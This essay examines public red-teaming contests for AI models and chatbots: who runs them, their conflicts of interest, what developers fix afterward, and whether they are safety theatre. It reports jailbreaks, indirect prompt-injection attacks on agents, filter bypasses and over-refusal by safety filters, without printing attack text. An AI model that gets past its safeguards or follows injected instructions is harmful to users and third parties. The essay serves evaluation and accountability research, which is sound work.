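Naming the models was a clear improvement on DEF CON, because customers could see whose product did badly. In 2025, though, Gray Swan still kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request. The contest paper lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the companies tested, but neither made any of the 15 models named in Gray Swan's results, so their models must have been among the seven. Google DeepMind was also a sponsor. The paper later gave some results for named Gemini models, but not their place in the ranking.

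The paper on the second contest named every model. CAISI wrote that such comparisons could help people choose models for agents, but its summary did not name the best or the worst, so readers had to find them in the paper.

Government access to the data is new too. UK AISI and CAISI received every attack from the second contest and can run the full test themselves rather than rely on Gray Swan's figures. The researchers released 95 attacks to the public, about 1% of those that succeeded, choosing ones that worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any closed model.

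Holding back the rest makes sense, because a published collection of working attacks would help criminals. But *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the data from a Microsoft contest on indirect attacks. Gray Swan's arrangement lets public officials check the results, but everyone else has to trust the officials or the company.

### A company with customers on the leaderboard

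Gray Swan sells security products to the developers it ranks. It also markets its contests to developers. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. The company has raised $40 million from investors to expand.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks that outside evaluators working inside AI companies have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The letter doesn't strictly apply to Gray Swan's contests, which are a different kind of test. But Gray Swan depends on AI developers for sales, which raises the same concern as Scale AI's dependence did at DEF CON.

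Developers also helped design the second contest. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's models. The paper's co-authors included staff from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but nobody from Google, whose model finished last.

Favouritism is still an unlikely explanation. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and a program checked most of the harmful actions. Meta helped build the scenarios, but the paper places Meta's entry, SecAlign, in the generally less robust group. Gray Swan also published a poor result for Google DeepMind, another of its clients.

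In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI found a similar divide when it tried to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. The test covered different models and a different type of attack, so it supports the ranking only loosely. But it shows that a small team can compare named models under identical conditions without inviting the public.

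Developers could more easily influence a contest through the choice of scenarios, because they know which attacks their models resist. Gray Swan published its scenarios, which at least lets outsiders look for such a bias. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to make the danger sound serious, and its summary of the results ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of its products.

### What is left for the crowd to do

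The contests compare models well because the organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure, but this leaves participants little to contribute except skill at attacking. A participant in the Arena who thinks an agent treats poor customers rudely, for example, gets no points for reporting it. In the Singapore exercise, by contrast, experts from nine countries helped decide what counted as bias.

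The 2025 targets fell into four groups: leaks of confidential information, harmful goals, prohibited content and prohibited actions. They did not include stereotypes or everyday mistakes. Gray Swan lists bias as a risk area in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but its own researchers write the tracker's benchmarks.

The format also favours a small group of experts. In the contest analysed in 2026, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote a family of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In 2025, 161 people won prizes, and the top ten on the leaderboard took about 31% of the money.

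This concentration does little harm in a security test, because learning whether the best attackers can succeed doesn't require a representative sample. It matters more when someone presents the contest as public participation. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people with varied cultural and linguistic perspectives, about 50 times the number in the second contest. Participants in that contest used languages other than English in only about 1,550 attempts, so the results are weak evidence of how agents behave in those languages.

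Gray Swan's entry rules are fairly open, admitting adults from anywhere except Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and nobody has to travel to a conference. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models, but attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than attacking chatbots did. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

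The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026, partly to keep amateurs involved, and added permanent beginners' challenges and training certificates. It also opened its richest contest so far that day, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect attacks and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, all developers, as sponsors. The main sponsor in 2025 was UK AISI.

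The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 had 4,508 participants, nearly ten times as many as the one analysed in the 2026 paper, which suggests that these competitions can attract larger crowds. About a quarter of the participants, 1,179 people, broke at least one model. Finding out whether they brought new ideas or mostly repeated familiar tricks would require analysing their attacks.

The contests can also lead to paid work for the most successful participants. The top ten in 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, and by June that year the company had hired more than ten participants as contractors, according to Gray Swan (2025). The relaunched Arena offers its best performers a route into commercial testing. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without their usual safeguards. A skilled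 amateur who moves from the public contest to a private one may do more to make models safer, but can no longer tell the public what they find.

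## What do developers change after a public test?

A flaw that someone finds in a public contest makes a model safer only if the developer does something about it. That takes several steps, and participants usually see only the first. In an invented example, a contestant gets a pharmacy's chatbot to recommend twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The full chain from finding to repair would run like this:

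1. Report: the contestant submits the conversation, with the name and version of the model.
2. Reproduce: the developer's staff ask the same question many times, because a model can give a different answer each time.
3. Measure: they ask about other drugs, in other words, to learn how common the mistake is.
4. Repair: they choose a way to prevent it.
5. Retest: they try new questions to see whether the repair works, and harmless ones to check that the chatbot still gives ordinary advice.
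6. Disclose: they tell the contestant and the public what they changed and what risk remains.

Whether developers act on a finding often depends on measurement. Paras, a practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, said that "you cannot make a policy on one example" because people push back. Staff look for similar cases until they see a pattern. If the harm is of a new kind, someone also has to define it, which Paras called "excruciatingly long" work. Because staff time is limited, work on the problem a company measures first delays work on the others.

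### Repairs and why they rarely last

The developer of the pharmacy chatbot would have several repairs to choose from:

| Repair | What the developer would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block answers that give a dose above the safe limit | May block correct answers or miss new wordings |
| Product change | Make the chatbot look up doses in an approved database | Protects only this product |
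| Fine-tuning | Train the existing model further on correct answers | Can disturb other behaviour |
| Next model's training | Remove bad dosing advice from the training data | The old model stays in use for months |
| Usage policy | Forbid people to use the chatbot for medical advice | Users can ignore it |
| Delayed release | Keep the chatbot off the market until it passes a test | Expensive, and too late if the product is already out |

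A programmer can usually find and correct the cause of an ordinary software bug, after which the same input no longer triggers it. A language model's answers about painkiller doses come from billions of numbers set during training, not from a single line of code, so a repair usually makes a bad answer less likely without ruling it out. Someone may later find a wording that the developer never tested. Zhì, another practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that there is "no such thing as the definitive patch" for these models.

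Developers often repair the software around the model, which can cause new problems. For example, some image generators add words such as "female" or "Black" to the user's request so that pictures of doctors are less uniform. Singh and colleagues trace the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced images of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers, to the same approach.

More fundamental fixes take longer. Peter, an auditor, expected red-teaming results to inform fine-tuning but not to justify retraining a large model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. Sometimes the problem comes from the training data. Google DeepMind researchers once found the same offensive joke repeated hundreds of times in the data and recommended removing the joke before training later models. Philip, a policy expert, thought OpenAI should not start training GPT-5 until it had addressed the problems red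 teamers found in GPT-4.

### Fixes that outsiders can trace

The best evidence that a public test changed something is a document that links a specific finding to a repair, ideally with failure rates before and after. A developer's use of contest data to train or test its models is weaker evidence, because the data may have made little difference. A mention of the event in a system card, which describes a product's tests and known flaws, is weaker still. A promise to learn from the results is the weakest evidence, because nobody can check it.

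The 2024 DEF CON contest did well by this standard. The organisers revised the model card for OLMo after one participant showed that the model invented laws and another showed that small changes to a request made it refuse less often. Anyone can match those revisions to the reports that prompted them. The revisions warned users about the flaws but did not fix them.

There seems to be no comparable record for the 2023 contest. AI Village's retrospective names no changes that any of the eight companies made because of it. The companies may have made some privately, since they had six months before the organisers published their findings. Outsiders couldn't confirm this from the published conversations, which don't show whose model failed.

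The clearest accounts of repairs come from tests that were closed to the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but they then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, perhaps because part of it was in ordinary software.

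From May to August 2025, the British institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed some product settings, corrected how it enforced some policies and trained its filters further. The institute then tested again, and the two teams met about once a week.

This is OpenAI's account of its own work, but it also reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. The government testers had advantages that contestants rarely get, including OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring systems. They could also test the repairs. Public contests usually end before the developer has repaired anything, so the people who found a flaw don't get to attack the new version. A developer could invite the winners back to test it.

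### Anthropic's challenge to its filters

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the filters as separate AI models that check what the user types and what Claude writes. Anthropic trains them on examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. It worries most about these because it expects someone building such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

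Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one got past the filters on all eight levels in the first five days. In the last two days, four individuals or teams did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid only these four, for a total of $55,000. That is about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours it estimated all participants had spent on the challenge.

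HackerOne, the bug bounty company that worked on the event, gives the number of participants as 339 in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That is too low, because 339 is the number of people who got past the filters on the first question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Neither account gives the number who tried and failed.

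Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. This made the results easier to interpret, but it also prevented anyone from testing a repair. Claude graded the answers, and Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of its decisions. Staff also regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one level short.

Afterwards, Anthropic promised to "incorporate what we find into future iterations of the system". HackerOne wrote that participants had helped strengthen Claude's protections, but named no specific change.

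In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind. It supported the release by citing the challenge as part of its case that the protections were good enough, which was the first documented use of the public's work. It noted that only four of the 339 participants had answered all eight questions, and that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges limits to this evidence. The filters in the new product were smaller than the ones the public had attacked, and Anthropic could not guarantee that they were as strong. The new filters also covered only biological weapons at first, while the challenge had asked about chemical ones.

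Anthropic made more practical use of an earlier, invitation-only bounty, in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. It used successful attacks from its outside bounty testing to test later filters. Its previous system scored 93.1% on these attacks, and the version it was preparing to release scored 98.3%.

The company also used about 16,000 prompts from invited testers in an experiment. It split them by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a filter on the results. The success rate of the later attacks then fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, and testing it took another hour or two. But the new filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions in a set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

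Anthropic compared results on the same attacks with and without the extra training, so this is good evidence that a crowd's attacks can improve a filter. But the later attacks came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones, and a new group of attackers might have done better. Anthropic also wrote that it had effective repairs for every jailbreak its bounties and other tests had revealed. The published report, which omits sensitive material, does not match those repairs to particular findings.

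Anthropic then moved from open challenges to vetted testers. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased filters, and made the bounty permanent when Claude Opus 4 came out. New researchers have to apply for an invitation. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a reported jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the danger. Anyone can still use the form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, but only to report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. OpenAI also asked researchers to apply for its GPT-5 bounty, which had a top prize of $25,000.

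### Did the challenge cause the later improvement?

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version of the filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the old version was vulnerable partly because it checked questions and answers separately. The new version checks each answer together with the question that prompted it.

This could be the repair that Anthropic promised after the public challenge. One of the weaknesses it addresses closely resembles a tactic that Anthropic listed among the most successful in that challenge. But in its announcement, Anthropic credits "additional adversarial testing" with finding the weaknesses, and so do Cunningham and colleagues. The challenge may have shown the researchers where to look, but they do not attribute the repair to it.

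The test results improved too. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 queries to the older filters and one in 198,000 queries to the new system. A flaw counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate fell by almost three quarters, but with so few flaws this could be luck. If both systems were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time.

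The tests also differed between rounds. The researchers changed the questions, the bounty payments and the model behind the filters, although they doubt that the change of model mattered much. Results depended on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

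The new filters are probably better, but not necessarily because of the public challenge. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK institute had also tested prototypes, and Anthropic's own staff were working on the filters throughout, so any of them could have found the same weakness. The new filters also wrongly refuse only 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38%. The challenge probably did little to reduce that rate, because participants were trying to get forbidden answers, not checking whether harmless questions were refused.

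The same problem arises with Gray Swan's second agent contest. Attacks that succeeded in the contest worked much less often against Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have trained the new model to resist such attacks, or improved its defences for other reasons. Contestants had also adjusted their attacks until they worked on older models, so almost any new model would probably have resisted more of them.

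A developer could distinguish between these explanations by telling its engineers about a random half of the minor flaws found in a contest and holding back the rest for a few weeks. If the flaws the engineers knew about became much rarer while the others didn't, the contest would be the most likely cause. The developer shouldn't try this with flaws that could help someone build a weapon.

### OpenAI's open-model challenge

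OpenAI's 2025 challenge had a much bigger prize fund but left less evidence of repairs. On 5 August the company released two models that anyone may download and modify (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). At the same time, it asked the public to find new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Because the model was already out, participants' findings could not delay its release.

Turkmenportal reports that teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and that ten winning teams would get $50,000 each. Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories were to judge the entries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an entry could describe up to five flaws and had to include a detailed report that others could reproduce. That rule would have saved OpenAI some work, since many reports from earlier contests contained only a single odd reply.

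MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre whose team did well, reports more than 5,900 participants but only about 600 entries. Even if every entry came from a team of five, that would account for little more than 3,000 people, so many participants never submitted anything. Holistic AI (2025) and University College London won one of the ten prizes for comparing how a model fails alone with how it fails as part of an agent.

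The challenge ended with an online symposium at which fifteen teams presented their work. Durner, one of the presenters, describes it in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Durner's favourite project included code for repeating the analysis and found a flaw that also affected o4-mini. OpenAI ran that model on its own servers, so the company could have repaired it and reported the result.

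OpenAI does not appear to have published a report on the challenge's findings or a dataset, or to have attributed any fix to the challenge. It had written that "every new issue found can become a reusable test", which describes what it might do with the results. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025), a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for consulting outsiders but asked for a public account of which risks it chose to address and why. Weedon also wanted to know whether the findings led to "meaningful changes or merely documentation".

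Weedon also notes that OpenAI cannot enforce safeguards on models that people have downloaded, or take the models back. It could release a corrected version, but anyone could keep using the old one. People who build products on gpt-oss can add their own filters, so the participants' published write-ups may be more useful to them than to OpenAI.

OpenAI gave a much fuller answer to experts who had reviewed its work on the same models. Before the release, OpenAI had trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous they could become. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. An appendix to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists which ones it adopted and which it didn't.

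METR considered six of its recommendations especially urgent and believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed each of them. For example, one biology test had exaggerated how well the models performed, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. These changes were to OpenAI's tests, not its models, but OpenAI could make a similar list of the serious findings from a public challenge, with a reason next to each one it decided not to act on.

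### What hired testers hear back

Outside red teamers hired by developers, like participants in public tests, can be left wondering what changed. Singh and colleagues report that developers rarely told them what had been done about the problems they found. David, who had worked on one such exercise, recalled developers saying they might use the testers' prompts to update their safety filters. The content policy also seemed open to change. David never learned whether the filters or the policy changed.

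Will, another practitioner, called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results. Hired testers often had to sign confidentiality agreements, and publishing a safety problem after reporting it to the company could have broken the agreement. Some testers therefore did not tell the developer about problems they might want to write about later.

Most of these interviews took place in 2023, and OpenAI's later exchanges with METR and the government institutes show that developers can do better. Ordinary users still get the least feedback. Kabir, who works on AI ethics in industry, pointed out that people can rate a chatbot's answer or press a report button, but can't find out whether their ratings and reports affect later training.

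### Reporting first and publishing later

In the DEF CON medical device lab that inspired AI Village's organisers, participants reported each flaw to the manufacturer before telling anyone else, so that it could start work on a repair. Once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw, the finder could publish it and take credit, which AI Village describes as the lab's reward.

The lab's rule gave the finder a reason to care whether the manufacturer fixed the flaw. In the 2023 AI contest, players earned their points as soon as a grader accepted an entry, and the companies' six-month period ended whether or not they had repaired anything. But under the lab's rule, a manufacturer that never fixes a flaw could keep the finder waiting indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure prevents this by setting a date after which the finder may publish even if the flaw hasn't been fixed.

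Singh and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure for high-risk flaws in AI. They base this on the process promoted by the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle software vulnerabilities. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee for extending coordinated disclosure to AI flaws that aren't security holes. A period of private discussion could be especially useful for such flaws, because the finder and the developer may disagree about whether a reply is biased or harmful.

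Applying the process to AI raises problems that device makers seldom face. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so whoever finds it may have to warn several developers at once. Customers also adapt models for their own products, and the original developer may have no control over those versions. Jasmine, who trains models, told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce a harm are often far removed from those with the power to do it.

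The two sides also need to agree on what counts as fixed. If no patch is final, they could set a maximum failure rate for the repaired model on new prompts. For the pharmacy chatbot, that might mean giving no dangerous doses in answers to 3,000 varied questions, along with a check that it still answers ordinary ones.

Singh and colleagues warn that companies required to publish every result may run fewer or easier tests. In computer security, some organisations have switched off weak machines before a test to avoid embarrassment. Publishing a flaw too early can also help criminals.

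A developer can still answer the people who report flaws. It could confirm receipt, say whether it reproduced the problem, and give the failure rate before and after any repair. If it decided to do nothing, it could explain why, and the finder would be free to publish the disagreement once the agreed time was up. Finders who tested the model uninvited would also need a safe harbour, or they might lose their accounts for making the report.

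## Is the charge of safety theatre fair?

Outsiders can trace few repairs to public tests, and critics call a test that changes nothing "safety theatre". The phrase adapts a term from counterterrorism. According to the profile *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" in 2003 for new measures that conveyed safety but accomplished little. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the example of uniformed guards who check visitors' photo ID in office buildings. The guards look like security, but nobody has explained how checking that a visitor has an ID card protects anyone inside.

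The charge fits a public red-teaming event only if the event reassures people, does little to reduce risk, and has an audience likely to mistake the reassurance for safety. Nobody has to intend this. Schneier traces security theatre to frightened people who need something done and politicians who want to respond, and both groups can be sincere.

People are more likely to make this mistake about some risks than others. Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people's sense of security tends to match reality when they have enough examples to judge by and aren't too swayed by emotion. Society can check whether a new burglar alarm works by looking at crime rates. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it installed an antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether the system worked.

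Chatbots pose a risk of both everyday errors and rare disasters. Users will soon notice if a chatbot still gets sums wrong after a public test. But they can't tell whether the test made it less likely to help someone build a weapon, so a useless test for rare disasters could reassure people for years.

Schneier has also defended some security theatre. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. Only about one American baby in 375,000 was abducted, so the tags mainly calm parents whose fear exceeds the danger. It is harder to defend public red teaming as a way to calm excessive fear of AI, because nobody has figures for the worst risks of advanced AI comparable to the abduction figures Schneier used.

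### What the critics concluded

The best-known version of the charge is in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, by Feffer and colleagues. They surveyed 104 research papers and six exercises: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of Gopher, Anthropic's tests of its first two Claude models, and the 2023 DEF CON contest. For each exercise, they compared how red teaming and success were defined, which model was tested and at what stage, which risks were looked for or missed, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the findings.

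The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Crowds spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the developers' own efforts lasted six or seven months. With so little time, crowds tended to look for easy failures, which could leave harder problems untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed them.

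The research was just as varied. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 with harms that everyone would recognise, such as leaked private data. Another 14 covered both, and two covered neither. Even Google complained to NIST that people often used "red-teaming" as a catch-all for AI safety tests.

Feffer and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion than their subtitle suggests. They call red teaming potentially "a valuable big-tent idea" and accept that companies may use it effectively in private. But they say that presenting it as "a panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theatre. Their criticism is of how the tests are presented, so it would not apply to a modest test that nobody oversells.

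Their evidence also bears only partly on public events, because DEF CON was the only one of the six cases open to the public. They found their cases by searching for published reports, so a company that quietly shelved a model after a bad test would probably not appear in the sample. The absence of withheld models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They also report that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and such findings can reduce risk if somebody acts on them.

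Friedler, Singh and colleagues had reached a similar view soon after DEF CON in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that red teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, outsiders have full access to the system, other kinds of assessment accompany it, and the people responsible have set aside resources for repairs. Red teaming doesn't work as a "seal of approval", because it covers only the tests that people ran.

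By these standards, the DEF CON contest was unusually open but poorly designed for discovery. Friedler and colleagues argue that the organisers ruled out finding "unknown unknowns" by fixing all 21 challenges in advance. Some participants doubted that the event counted as red teaming. AI Village later admitted that the contest had uncovered no previously unknown flaws, which supports these criticisms.

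Spelda and Stritecky (2025) go further in *Security practices in AI development*, arguing that neither safety training nor red teaming can guarantee that a model is safe, since nobody can test more than a small sample of its possible responses. They say policymakers wanted guarantees anyway, so companies used the routine of testing to manage public unease about powerful models developed in private for profit. In their view, red teaming made companies' safety claims acceptable even though these methods could not back them up.

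That is close to a full charge of theatre, but it sets a high standard for a test. Crash tests don't guarantee that a car is safe either, but they still help engineers build safer cars. Spelda and Stritecky base their argument on the limits of the methods and on companies' announcements. The announcements can show what developers wanted people to believe, but not how many people believed it.

### When checking becomes a ritual

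Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that depend on ceremony to avoid inspection, but the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how inspection could itself become the ceremony. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999) argues that political demands for accountability led to a great expansion of auditing, and that people came to expect more from audits than audits could deliver. Audits also impose their own values on the organisations they examine, sometimes with harmful results.

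In an invented example, inspectors judge a school by its lesson plans because plans are easier to check than learning. Teachers then write better plans but have less time to teach. Although nobody lies or avoids inspection, the inspectors record an improvement and parents feel reassured while the pupils learn less than before.

A developer could respond to red teaming in the same way. If a contest counts only leaked secrets, the developer can improve its score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. NIST's pilot and Gray Swan's 2025 contest guarded against this by also counting needless refusals or rewarding people for finding them. But a contest can't correct for every harm it leaves out, and a developer with limited staff will probably work on the harms that are publicly scored.

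Very different checks are called audits, and some have legal force and catch real errors, so Power's argument doesn't make every audit a ritual. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), a self-critical look back at the thesis, Power observes that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. Red teaming fits that description, since it began as a way to find weaknesses and companies now also use it to provide assurance. Those purposes can conflict, because a security team wants to find as many flaws as it can and a company seeking assurance would rather the team found few.

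### Does anyone feel reassured?

No survey or experiment seems to have measured whether a public red-teaming event makes people trust AI more. Critics often assume that the events reassure the public, which is half of the charge of safety theatre.

Research on other kinds of checks gives mixed hints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to both companies' self-assessments and direct government testing. It also cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims seem more credible. But people who want independent tests may not feel safer after hearing about one, and they may not see a contest at a hacker conference as an audit.

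Studies disagree about whether labels and certificates raise trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews some of them. Seals of assurance raised shoppers' trust in online stores, but a 2024 study found that certification labels for AI had no effect. Other researchers proposed that labels raise trust only in systems that seem fairly untrustworthy to begin with. If this also holds for red teaming, a public test would do most to reassure people about the products they have most reason to doubt.

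*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has meaningful consequences. If the public behaves this way, the charge of theatre is weaker, because the charge assumes that people overlook a test's lack of consequences and feel reassured anyway.

An experiment could test whether the charge is fair. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views on AI, including how far testing can prevent harm from it, before and after they read a set of articles. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views, but articles about AI's dangers shifted them substantially. A single reading session can therefore change opinions about AI, although none of the articles was designed to test the effect of a red-teaming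 event.

Researchers could use the same method with three versions of a news story about a new chatbot. The first would not mention testing, the second would say that thousands of volunteers had attacked the chatbot, and the third would add that the company had no duty to fix what they found. If the second and third stories raised trust equally, people would be treating the test as protection whether or not anyone had to act on it. If trust fell back among readers of the third story, stating the terms plainly might be enough to prevent the confusion.

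### The case for the defence

People who take part in a public test may well come away less reassured, because they have watched chatbots fail. One organiser told Singh and colleagues that participants leave less inclined to trust chatbots. Much of the press coverage of DEF CON was about chatbots breaking their rules. If the event reassured anyone, it was probably people who heard only the official announcements.

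Public tests can also pressure companies by embarrassing them. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, told OpenAI, and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after publication, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. Publicity may have prompted the fix, though OpenAI might just have needed the time. In either case, the researchers could embarrass the company only because they named its product. The DEF CON organisers gave up that pressure in 2023 when they agreed to anonymity, while Gray Swan's later contests mostly kept it.

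Defenders can also argue that contests train people to test models. The top earner at the 2024 DEF CON contest had not heard of model evaluations before the event, and Gray Swan has hired some of its best contestants. Sven Cattell of AI Village writes in DEF CON Franklin's almanack that participants in 2024 built better tests for security topics than the existing ones. Cattell ran the contest, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But a contest that trains skilled testers can reduce risk later, even if no company fixes anything found during the event.

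Finally, defenders argue that voluntary events create habits that lawmakers can later turn into duties. Friedler and colleagues criticised the DEF CON contest but thought its openness might be "a useful new norm" for AI. So far, governments have mostly written rules for testing by specialists rather than by the public.

These arguments work best against the claim that public tests achieve nothing. But the organisers and officials who promoted the tests also described them as independent assessment or oversight, and teaching people about a flaw doesn't hold a company accountable for it.

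### Five events and four questions

The charge is easier to judge one event at a time, so the table applies the four control questions to five events. Its last column covers only duties in the published terms, so it may miss private commitments a company has made.

| Event | Who set the scope? | Who took part? | Who held and published the findings? | Who had to act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
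| DEF CON contest, 2023 | Organisers, with help from the companies and the White House | Conference visitors and invited students | Organisers, nearly eight months later and without company names | Nobody |
| CAMLIS exercise, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and NIST, for products that companies offered | About 30 top scorers from an online round | NIST did not publish the report | Nobody |
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | A government agency, with experts from nine countries | 54 experts and 308 people online | The agency, within about two months | Nobody |
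| Gray Swan agent contest analysed in 2026 | Gray Swan, with advice from developers and government institutes | 464 people, under rules open to most adults | Gray Swan, with model names; most attacks went only to developers and institutes | Nobody |
| Anthropic's filter challenge, 2025 | Anthropic | Anyone who wished to; at least 339 people | Anthropic, in summary | Nobody, though Anthropic promised to use the findings |

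The charge fits the 2023 DEF CON contest best. The White House publicised it as an independent assessment, the companies took credit for joining, and outsiders can't trace any repairs to it. Even so, the organisers published unflattering results, and nobody has shown that the public felt safer.

The charge of safety theatre doesn't fit the CAMLIS exercise well. The testers found real flaws, and the exercise's failing was secrecy, since the public heard little about the event, let alone its results. The charge doesn't fit the Singapore challenge well either, because the agency used it to announce that leading models were biased. It would fit better if the agency or the developers cited the challenge as protection without showing that the bias had fallen.

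Gray Swan's contest could plausibly reduce risk, because it lets customers compare named products and gives developers attacks to train against. But it covered one kind of attack, and a company that advertised a good ranking as proof of general safety would be making the claim that Feffer and colleagues criticise.

The charge is partly fair to Anthropic's challenge. The company used the results to support the release of Claude Opus 4, so it did seek reassurance from them. But the results were also evidence, because only four participants had got through all eight questions. Anthropic disclosed in its technical report that the released filters differed from the ones the public had attacked, so people who read the report are less likely to confuse the two.

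Schneier observed that the measures that work best against terrorism are largely invisible. In AI, too, the best-documented fixes followed government tests that the public couldn't attend. A public event may still be worth holding, but its visibility doesn't show that it made anything safer.

### Terms that would answer the charge

Organisers could answer most of the charge of safety theatre by agreeing on four terms before a test begins. An outside body would set the scope. Someone other than the developer would publish the results on a fixed date. The developer would reply in writing to each serious finding by a deadline, and outsiders would then test the repaired model.

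CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* points out that when a company organises an exercise, its predictions about the model's effects shape who joins the team, what they test and what the company does afterwards. An outside body wouldn't share the company's blind spots, but it would have its own, and it would know less about the product. It could waste a test on harms the company had already dealt with. To limit this, it could consult the company first and publish any of the company's objections that it overruled.

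The scope should also leave testers time to look for problems that nobody listed. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. The later project with students in Ghana, Nigeria and India came closer, but it took twelve weeks and needed money for pay, training and counselling.

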